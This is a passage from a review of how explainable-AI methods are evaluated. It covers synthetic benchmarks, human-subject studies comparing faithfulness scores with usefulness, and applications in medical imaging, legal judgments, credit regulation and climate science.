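| Flat shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Flat shapes | Hard | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
| 3D shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| 3D shapes | Hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
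| Brain MRI | Soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain MRI | Hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Chest CT | Soft | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| Chest CT | Hard | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Grad-CAM |

On flat shapes, three different methods came first in the hard version, depending on how the researchers drew the target. On brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM always came first in the soft version and Grad-CAM in the hard version, however the target was drawn. The kind of data mattered even more. Saliency came last in all eight comparisons on flat shapes and first in seven of the eight on chest scans, although only 50 of the chest scans had annotations.

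In their own analysis, the researchers examined which drawing suits each method best. They compared the order of the four drawings in the soft and hard versions, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The correlation was 0.67 for flat shapes, 0.42 for both 3D shapes and brain scans, and −0.17 for chest scans, where the best drawing changed for three of the four methods. They also tried ten cut-offs for the hard versions, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. The pointing game was highly stable because it depends only on the highest weight, while Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive to the cut-off.

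They advise researchers to choose metrics that match the pattern of an explanation, such as overlap for compact patches, and to report soft and hard versions side by side. Matching helps to describe a single method but is risky for comparing methods, because each would then be scored with the metric that suits it. They also state that a high score does not establish that an explanation is faithful or useful. In the two medical datasets, the reference explanations are human annotations, so even a ranking that never changed would only have shown which heatmaps agree best with the annotators.

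### From simple shapes to large models

Tests with known answers run automatically once someone has built them. But they measure how well an explanation method works on a test model, not the quality of the explanation a bank sends to a particular applicant. The bank has to assume that a method that worked on the test will also work on its own system.

There is some evidence for that assumption. When Hesse and colleagues replaced their plain backgrounds and body parts with real backgrounds and textured parts, their results hardly changed. They also examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched to patches of training images, and only 510 of the matches involved the same part of the bird. An earlier study with human participants had also found that the network's matches made little sense to people.

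However, success on easy cases often does not carry over to other cases. Rankings of explanation methods changed with the network in FunnyBirds, with the type of data in the 2026 framework, and between shapes and scans in Karagoz and colleagues' study. Linear data are an especially weak test, because the impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients does not apply to linear models. The synthetic images also leave out much of what makes real images difficult, such as backgrounds that help predict the label.

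Defenders of these tests reply that a method's failure is informative even if its success is not. Hesse and colleagues accept that their cartoon birds do not represent natural images, but argue that the test is valuable as long as methods struggle to explain even the models trained on those birds. If a method cannot identify which part of a cartoon bird a network used, its performance gives no reason to trust it on a chest scan. On this view, synthetic tests are a first filter, and Hesse and colleagues recommend using them alongside tests on natural images.

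The argument is sound, but a failure rules out a method only with the settings used and for the question it was used to answer, and only if the answer key addresses that same question. Integrated Gradients would have failed CLEVR-XAI with a black baseline but did well with a grey one. On the tables, Kernel SHAP lost marks because it addressed a different question from the answer key.

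## Experiments with people: whether automatic scores predict usefulness

A test with known answers can show that an explanation is true of a model, but not that anyone can use it. Researchers test usefulness by giving people explanations and measuring what they do with them. These experiments are slow and expensive, but an automatic score could replace them if it reliably predicted their results.

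### Four tasks for participants

| Task | What a loan officer would do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Study explained decisions, then predict what the model will decide about other applicants | How well she has learned the model's rules |
| Deciding with AI help | See the model's prediction and an explanation, then decide who will repay | The accuracy of the person and the AI together |
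| Spotting errors | Accept or reject each of the model's predictions | Whether she relies on the model at the right times |
| Rating | Say how clear, helpful or trustworthy the explanation is | Her opinion of it |

The first task measures simulatability, and it has two versions, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, its output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered input. People can often guess the output without help, so the score given in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) subtracts this:

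simulatability = accuracy with the input and explanation − accuracy with the input alone

An explanation that merely encoded the model's answer would score very well in forward simulation, even though participants would learn nothing about how the model works. Some researchers therefore show explanations only while participants are learning and hide them during the test.

### Faithfulness scores and learning to predict a model

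*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used this design with 1,150 people recruited online. Excluding careless participants left about 30 in each group. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups also saw heatmaps while studying. A heatmap method's utility is its group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a group without heatmaps, combined over the rounds. In the last round of one task, for example, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 84.1% of the time, against 62.9% for those without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34.

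The researchers chose three tasks. In one, a model distinguished huskies from wolves using the background; in another, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart; and in the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model.

| Heatmaps shown while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
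| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The group a person was in accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy on huskies and wolves and 4% on leaves. No method helped on foxes. Saliency was among the least useful methods for huskies and tied for the most useful for leaves.

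Colin and colleagues then compared utility with the deletion score, a common metric for faithfulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This could mean that faithfulness is not enough to make a heatmap useful, or that the deletion score is a poor measure of faithfulness. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the deletion score's faults make the second hard to dismiss.

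Another automatic score did better. For each method, the researchers took the regions it highlighted in the two classes and calculated how similar those regions would look to a person. The higher this similarity, the less useful the heatmaps were. A heatmap can show that a fox's ears mattered, but not whether the model was detecting pointed ears or round ones. The researchers tested this score after seeing every method fail on foxes, and part of the correlation comes from the contrast between foxes and the other two tasks. The score may therefore be better at predicting which tasks suit heatmaps than which heatmap method to choose.

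### Scores for location and people's ability to spot errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence, and most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. For 150 correctly labelled photographs from each of two datasets, the researchers compared people's accuracy with three scores that measured whether the heatmap fell on the right object.

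The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on photographs of many kinds of objects, so the score accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for a second heatmap method on both datasets. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that heatmaps often highlight the main object whether or not the label is right, so a well-placed heatmap does little to help people judge the label.

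One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. They were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% with Grad-CAM. In Colin and colleagues' husky task, by contrast, heatmaps unrelated to the model had the lowest utility. The results may differ because people need information about a model to predict what it will do, but may be able to check a label from the photograph alone. An unfaithful explanation can therefore score well in label-checking experiments, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

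*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) tested people and a model on the same partial pictures. The 62 participants saw photographs of faces in which only the pixels ranked highest by an explanation method were visible, starting with 5% of the picture and rising to 60%, and judged whether each face was happy or angry. They did best with pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. Running the model on the same pictures, as a perturbation metric does, produced no consistent ranking of the methods.

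The human ranking was steadier, but it may not reflect insight into the model. Guided Backpropagation tends to trace edges even when the network's weights are randomised, and the outline of a mouth helps anyone recognise a smile.

### Question answering: scores that work for answers but not for explanations

For text, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, studied systems that answer a question from Wikipedia and list the sentences that support the answer. A public leaderboard compares those sentences with a list chosen by people. If *P* is the share of the system's sentences that are on the list, and *R* is the share of the list that the system found, the explanation's score is

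F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. The list has two sentences, one placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and one giving the Kalahari's area as 900,000 km². A system gave the right answer but cited only the first sentence and an irrelevant one, so its precision, recall and F1 were all 0.5. It would have scored the same if it had cited the second sentence instead of the first, although a reader could then have checked the number.

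The researchers collected ratings from 75 crowdworkers for ten real systems and five artificial ones. Five people rated 25 answers from each system. The researchers then ranked the systems by automatic score and by human rating, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Most values were below 0.5. The leaderboard's main score, which combines the answer and the explanation, correlated moderately with whether people thought the explanation showed how the system reached its answer.

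Scores for the answers did much better. A statistical analysis grouped measures that varied together, and it put the answer scores in one group with people's ratings of whether the answer was correct. No explanation score matched a particular human rating in this way. One of the scores that came closest checks whether the answer appears in the cited sentences, which would have detected the problem with the Kalahari example.

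The main score also seemed to track human ratings less well over time. When Schuff and colleagues compared systems submitted within 12 months of each other, the correlations with human ratings fell from moderately positive in the earlier periods to weak or negative in the later ones. This fits Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were just ten real systems across all the periods.

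Other studies found similarly weak correlations between automatic scores and human ratings of free-text explanations. Kayser and colleagues (2021) tested ten scores on explanations of answers about images, and the best had an average correlation of 0.29. Clinciu and colleagues (2021) tested 11 scores on another kind of text explanation, and the best reached 0.39. In the same study, people's ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated with each other at 0.82.

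### What people prefer and what helps them

Ratings are the easiest human measure to collect, but they often don't match how well people perform. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures of meals and simulated an AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its decisions with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In another, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

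| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meals |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Accuracy with similar meals when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy with ingredients when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task was misleading about which explanation people would prefer in use. It also showed no difference in accuracy between the explanations, while the real decisions showed a large one. People who judged the meals also preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

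They suspect that mental effort explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict an AI's decision, but when judging a meal they can skip it and accept the AI's advice. When 11 other people judged the meals while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Describing their reasoning may have made them read the explanations more carefully.

The same gap appears in lending. In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 371 people make decisions about German credit applicants or criminal defendants, with about 30 people in each group. The table shows the credit results, with ratings from 1 to 5. The model alone was right 68% of the time.

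| Shown with the applicant's data | Accuracy | "I trust the system's predictions" | "I understand the process" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 3.27 | 3.18 |
| Prediction and LIME | 60% | 3.57 | 3.97 |
| Prediction and SmoothGrad | 55% | 3.53 | 3.53 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 76% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Prediction and Integrated Gradients | 74% | 2.90 | 3.20 |

People who saw LIME explanations felt they understood the model best, but made no better decisions than people who saw no explanation. People who saw Integrated Gradients explanations trusted the system least and were among the most accurate. On the criminal justice data, accuracy was between 53% and 58% whatever people saw, so the large advantage of SHAP and Integrated Gradients disappeared.

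Misleading explanations can raise trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation hid the bias as when a truthful one revealed it.

Stefanowski describes a survey from a master's project by Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 students and researchers looked at photographs of familiar animals with up to six highlighted versions of each. They chose up to two as the best explanations, without knowing which method had produced which version. ProtoPNet scored highest overall with 1,045 points, followed by ACE (a concept-based method) with 763 and RISE with 643.

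The ranking depended on the animal and on the respondent. ProtoPNet won most clearly on zebras, pandas and tigers, while ACE won on bison and almost tied on elephants. Respondents who had used explanation methods before leaned towards ProtoPNet, while those who hadn't used them preferred ACE. Respondents also said which body parts matter for recognising each animal, and their answers corresponded to the methods they chose. ACE did well among people who expected to see an elephant's trunk, and ProtoPNet among those who expected a tiger's stripes.

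These people were choosing plausible explanations, meaning ones that matched their own way of recognising animals. Stefanowski concludes that surveys need the care psychologists take, not that they are useless. For example, a pilot study had shown that differences in the heatmaps' graphical style confused people, so Frackowiak redrew all the heatmaps in one style.

### Whether explanations improve decisions at all

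A score can only predict usefulness if explanations differ in how useful they are. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People with an AI's advice and explanations did better on average than people with no help. Adding explanations to the advice produced only a small gain over the advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be smaller. Performance did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and sets of examples.

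In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They set a harder standard by comparing each human-AI team with the human or the AI, whichever did better alone. They expressed the difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results.

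When people got explanations but never learned whether their decisions were right, the human-AI team did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When people got both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but the interval was −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none varied it experimentally, so some other difference between the studies may explain why the results differed.

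The two analyses are compatible. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised participants' accuracy from 68% to 74%, but the AI alone would have scored 75%. If feedback matters as much as Berger and colleagues suspect, the same explanation could help in one workplace and harm in another, but a score calculated only from the model and the explanation would be the same in both.

### Human results as a gold standard

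Researchers who find a weak correlation usually blame the automatic score, but the human measure may also be at fault. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment on everyday objects, each group had about 32 people, whose accuracy typically varied by about 8 percentage points. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(8²/32 + 8²/32) ≈ 4 points

The three groups with heatmaps differed by less than 2 points, so their order could easily be due to chance, and no metric could be expected to predict it.

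Noise in either measure also weakens the observed correlation. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. If a perfectly reliable automatic score had a true correlation of 0.6 with usefulness, and the human measure had a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation would be 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues' figures for single photographs could rest on as few as two people each, so their reliability was probably low. Ma and colleagues do not establish how noisy their human measures are. They report standard errors for accuracy of about 2 percentage points (a margin of error of about 4), which is what 600 independent decisions would give. But the decisions came from about 30 people making 20 each, and one person's decisions may be related, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

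Noise does not fully explain these results. In Clinciu and colleagues' study, the two human ratings agreed closely with each other but poorly with every automatic score. Biessmann and Refiano's participants ranked the three methods consistently.

Jacovi and Goldberg raised a more basic problem, which is that people cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. *AttributionLab* (2023) names confirmation bias as one reason. People can also misread a correct explanation. Schuff and colleagues cite their earlier finding that a word's length distorts how important readers think it is in a heatmap over text. A larger sample would make estimates of these errors more precise but would not remove the errors.

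Finally, human studies are hard to compare because researchers with similar goals measure success in different ways, as Shuai Ma (2024) found in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of such experiments. People's ability to predict a model's behavior is evidence that the explanation conveys something true about the model, but good decisions and high ratings are not.

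### What a score can reasonably predict

Automatic scores work best when people and the program judge the same thing against the same reference, as when both check whether an answer is correct. They can also set an upper limit on usefulness. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from an explanation beyond the information already in people's own decisions. The calculation was applied to two earlier experiments. It found useful extra information in the explanations from the first, where people had improved at judging whether hotel reviews were fake. It found almost none in those from the second, where people had improved little at judging whether a text was positive or negative. The method needs records of human decisions, so it is not fully automatic, and it explained results that were already known. But when an explanation adds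 nothing to what people know, the calculation can show without an experiment that it won't help them.

There is much less reason to expect a faithfulness score to predict preference, trust or the accuracy of a human-AI team, because those depend on what the reader knows, how hard they try, whether they get feedback and whether they are better at the task than the AI. Some benefits of explanations are also unrelated to the decision being explained. In two experiments with domain experts, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explaining an AI's general logic helped people judge their own ability more accurately, which made them better at choosing which tasks to give the AI.

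A faithfulness metric may therefore still measure faithfulness well even if it correlates weakly with usefulness. An auditor may need a faithful explanation even if lay people dislike it. However, a bank that wants to use a score instead of testing explanations on its loan officers would first have to show that the score tracks the officers' performance with that model and that kind of explanation. It would have to check again after developers begin to optimise for the score.

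## Studies in medicine, law, credit and climate science

A bank could check a score for explanation quality against its own loan officers' decisions, but the result might not hold in a hospital or a court, where people use explanations for other purposes. Some of these differences are simple enough to build into a metric once, but others change with the patient, the legal case or the applicant.

### Medicine: the right place and the right diagnosis

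When a model flags something on a chest X-ray, the radiologist needs the explanation to help her decide whether to believe the finding. Most systems offer a heatmap, on the assumption that she will notice if the model relied on the wrong part of the image. Researchers often score these heatmaps with localisation metrics, which compare the highlighted area with the area that experts marked.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. A second group of radiologists outlined the same findings, so that the researchers could score people and heatmaps the same way. Grad-CAM was the best method overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average 27% lower than the second group's,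 and its strongest point fell inside the reference outline 29% less often. Heatmaps did worst on small or irregularly shaped findings. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower.

The reference is itself uncertain, since the radiologists' best average overlap with it was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts. Radiologists use their discretion about where a disease ends, and hospitals teach them differently, so their outlines vary more than most people's outlines of a cat in a photograph would. For consolidation, in which part of the lung fills with fluid or other material, the heatmaps overlapped with the reference 56% more than the second group of radiologists did.

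A low score can also have more than one cause. The heatmap may accurately show that the model used the wrong part of the image, or it may misrepresent a model that used the right part, in which case a hospital might reject a good model. Saporta and colleagues point out that it is difficult or impossible to tell from the score alone which of these happened.

A heatmap in the right place may still not support a diagnosis. A white patch on an X-ray can be an infection or a tumour, and a heatmap that covers the patch is consistent with either. Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia out of their comparison because it is a clinical diagnosis, which radiologists do not make from the image alone. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing AI explanations in medicine, therefore treats clinical relevance and plausibility as separate criteria. If the task is to assess breast density,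 for example, the explanation has to focus on the dense tissue in the mammogram, and a heatmap that outlines a lump would not help, however accurate the outline.

### Brain scans and a metric built with surgeons

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, studied a model that graded brain tumours from four types of MRI scan of the same patient. The six neurosurgeons who rated its heatmaps gave some scans more weight than others. One reported spending 90% of the reading time on the scan taken with a contrast agent. A heatmap that located the tumour very well on another scan got 75 out of 100 because the surgeon rating it wanted it to prioritise the contrast scan.

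Ordinary overlap does not take such priorities into account, so Jin and colleagues designed a metric that does. For each type of scan *m*, let *sₘ* be the share of the heatmap's weight on that scan that falls inside the tumour, and let *φₘ* be the scan's importance. The score is

MSFI = Σ *φₘsₘ* / Σ *φₘ*

where MSFI stands for "modality-specific feature importance". Suppose there are only two scans, with importance 0.9 and 0.1. One heatmap puts 80% of its weight inside the tumour on the important scan and 20% on the other, and a second heatmap does the reverse. A plain average gives both 0.5, but their MSFI scores are 0.74 and 0.26.

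The researchers calculated the importance of each scan as a Shapley value, using the model's accuracy when they blanked out the tumour in different combinations of scans. This value therefore reflects which scans the model relies on, which may not be the ones surgeons prefer. The score does not depend on how a heatmap divides its weight between scans, because each share is calculated within one scan. A heatmap could be a hundred times brighter on the least important scan without losing points, so Jin and colleagues use a second metric that compares the heatmap's ranking of the scans with their importance to the model.

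One study tested 16 heatmap methods against two clinical requirements and concluded that none met them. The first requirement is faithfulness. The second is that a doctor's judgement of how plausible an explanation is should indicate whether the model's decision is right. Average plausibility, which most studies report, does not measure this. A method that always produced plausible heatmaps would get an excellent average, but doctors could not use it to find the model's mistakes.

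Few researchers have tested explanations this thoroughly. Jin and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on explaining medical image models. To evaluate the explanations, 35% of the papers used only computed metrics, 8% asked doctors, and 5% did both.

### Plausible heatmaps for wrong readings

Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. But the model had classified all 100 images correctly, so nobody could tell whether heatmaps from wrong predictions would have looked any less plausible.

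Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They trained two models on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford Hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. They measured the plausibility of a heatmap by its "enrichment":

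enrichment = share of the heatmap's weight inside the chest / share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap's weight, enrichment is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1.

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were wrong, so a signal that identified the errors would have been useful. The table shows how well two signals did this for one of the models, a convolutional network. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector built from the model's confidence at the training hospital.

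| Hospital | Heatmap enrichment | Model's confidence | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

Among flags with similar confidence, those with more enriched heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi. The detector had learned the training hospital's pattern, so using enrichment made it perform worse in Hanoi. Much of the reversal probably came from differences in the mix of diseases, since enrichment was almost useless at both places when each finding was considered separately. For the second model, a vision transformer, enrichment was never much better than guessing.

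Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for a disease, and that this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. Their heatmaps had also passed the test of scrambling the model, which showed that they depended on what the model had learned, but they gave little indication of when the model was wrong.

The measure is coarse because it covers the whole chest rather than the particular abnormality. The researchers also did not test how radiologists would use the heatmaps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much more favourable result from an experiment in which three radiologists read 912 images, first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they always saw the heatmaps second, so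 some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same scans twice.

### Law: human rights judgments

Courts have to justify their decisions on legal grounds, so an explanation of a model that predicts those decisions should identify facts that a lawyer would accept as reasons for the outcome. Faithfulness metrics do not test this, because an explanation can accurately show that a model relied on words with no legal significance.

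*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) studied a language model trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Even preparing the data took legal knowledge. In one earlier dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation belonged in that category. The court had declared most of the others wholly or partly inadmissible.

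The researchers tested two methods that explain a prediction by extracting passages from the case. MaRC searches for a set of passages that is short, enough for the prediction by itself, and damaging to the prediction if removed. ISR tries several feature attribution methods on each case and picks the passages whose removal changes the prediction most. Two metrics then measured faithfulness. If *p* is the model's confidence in its original prediction, the raw scores are

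sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(whole text) − *p*(extracts only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without extracts))

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then rescaled using the model's confidence on a blank text. Suppose the confidence is 0.9 for the whole text, 0.8 for the extracts alone, 0.6 without the extracts and 0.5 for a blank text. Sufficiency is 0.9 for the extracts and 0.6 for the blank text, so the rescaled score is (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. Comprehensiveness is 0.3, and dividing it by the same 0.4 also gives 0.75. Neither calculation requires the extracts to make sense to a reader.

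For the human evaluation, one legal expert (Expert A) read the facts of ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on the right to private and family life. Expert A knew that the court had found a violation in each case and marked the passages that supported this outcome. A second expert (Expert B) then read three sets of extracts per case, from Expert A, MaRC and ISR, without seeing the rest of the case. For each of the 30 sets, Expert B judged whether the extracts supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to reach it.

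| | Random | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled sufficiency | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Rescaled comprehensiveness | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cases in which Expert B answered no to both questions | not tested | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of the methods tested, but Expert B still rejected most of its extracts on both counts. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", or dates and paragraph numbers cut off in the middle. Expert A had marked whole paragraphs or long continuous passages that kept the events in order. Expert A's explanations were also more compact, at 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words) against 5,183 for MaRC.

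The two results are compatible. The model may have relied on fragments that mean nothing to a lawyer, in which case the explanations were faithful but the model's reasons were bad. The extraction methods also contributed to the problem. The researchers had set ISR to look for passages as short as five tokens, so it could easily cut a sentence in half.

The automatic scores also conflicted. MaRC beat ISR on both faithfulness metrics, but ISR did better when the researchers removed the extracts and retrained the model. Extracts based on the model's attention weights had a sufficiency score of only 0.26, yet the model predicted outcomes more accurately from them than from any other extracts.

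Namazov and colleagues then asked three language models to answer the same two questions as Expert B. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best result was 0.40, from Llama 3.1 on whether the extracts were sufficient, but there were so few documents that the 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.71. On whether the extracts supported the outcome, Llama 3.1 reached 0.29, while Gemma 2 scored −0.23, which is worse than chance. Showing the models examples of Expert B's judgements improved Gemma's agreement but reduced Llama's.

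These were open models from 2023 and 2024, well behind the best of 2026, so newer ones might do better. The human standard is also limited because only one expert judged the extracts. Another expert might have answered some questions differently, since the four lawyers who worked through twelve pilot decisions to agree on the guidelines disagreed at first.

### Credit: what lenders owe a refused applicant

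American and European law both entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, but they describe it differently.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for refusing credit, taken from the factors they actually scored. A typical reason is that the applicant's card balances are too high compared with her credit limits. Telling her only that she missed a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

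In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer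 may see.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The systems covered include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision using a model's score. In the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, but these are in a different chapter from Article 86.

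General metrics do not measure compliance with these rules. The bank's complete formula would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would fail the EU court's test. A counterfactual might pass that test without giving the principal reason that American law requires. Suppose our applicant was refused mainly because of her low balance, but would have got the loan if she had earned $20,000 more. A counterfactual about her income would be true but would omit the main reason.

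None of these legal texts gives a way to score how "specific" or "intelligible" an explanation is. A program could reject banned phrases such as "failed to achieve a qualifying score", but this would not settle whether "balance too low" is specific enough or whether the letter should give the amount and the period. It could measure intelligibility by counting words or factors, but a short letter about "revolving utilisation" may confuse an applicant more than a longer one in plain English.

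Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, worked out what a metric would need in order to help companies comply with the draft AI Act. They named four requirements:

- It should measure how well explanations help people assess risks to the rights and freedoms of those affected.
- It should work for every kind of AI model that the Act covers.
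- It should adapt to the needs of different readers and to all the high-risk uses.
- It should itself be intelligible and open to inspection, with results that others can reproduce.

The third and fourth requirements are hard to satisfy together. Judging whether an explanation suits a particular reader is partly subjective, but Sovrano and colleagues cite subjective evaluation as an example of what makes a metric's results impossible to reproduce. They also treat truth as separate from explainability, because a wrong explanation can still be a good one by their criteria, as has often happened in science. A lender could therefore score well on such a metric by giving a reason that its model never used, which American law forbids. The 2021 draft did not yet contain Article 86, so the four requirements come from duties towards the organisations that use AI systems and the authorities that check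 them, not from the rights of a refused applicant.

The final Act did not resolve the problem. Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that because there are no agreed metrics, any explanation is currently acceptable and auditors have nothing to measure it against.

### Climate science: when the location is the question

Climate scientists use explanations to learn about the climate as well as to check models. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict the decade from a map of one year's temperatures. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate simulation covering 1920 to 2080. An earlier study of the same task had used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to identify the regions that indicated the decade, and found the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia. Bommer and colleagues showed that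 other methods highlight different areas, which could lead scientists to different conclusions about the climate.

Localisation metrics are difficult to use here because a climate scientist may be using the heatmap to find out where the signal is, whereas a radiologist can outline a tumour before seeing the heatmap. If the regions from the earlier study were used as the ground truth, the scores would favour methods that agree with LRP. Compactness can also be misleading, because a warming signal may be spread over much of the globe, and an accurate map of it would then score poorly.

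Bommer and colleagues chose five properties: stability, faithfulness, compactness, localisation, and whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model. For the simpler of their two networks they used two metrics for each property, which reduces the dependence on any one calculation. They then borrowed an idea from weather forecasting, where a forecast's "skill" is its improvement over a simple reference. The usual formula is

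skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

and their reference was a random explanation. This puts different metrics on a more comparable scale and shows whether a method is better than nothing, although it does not make one property worth as much as another.

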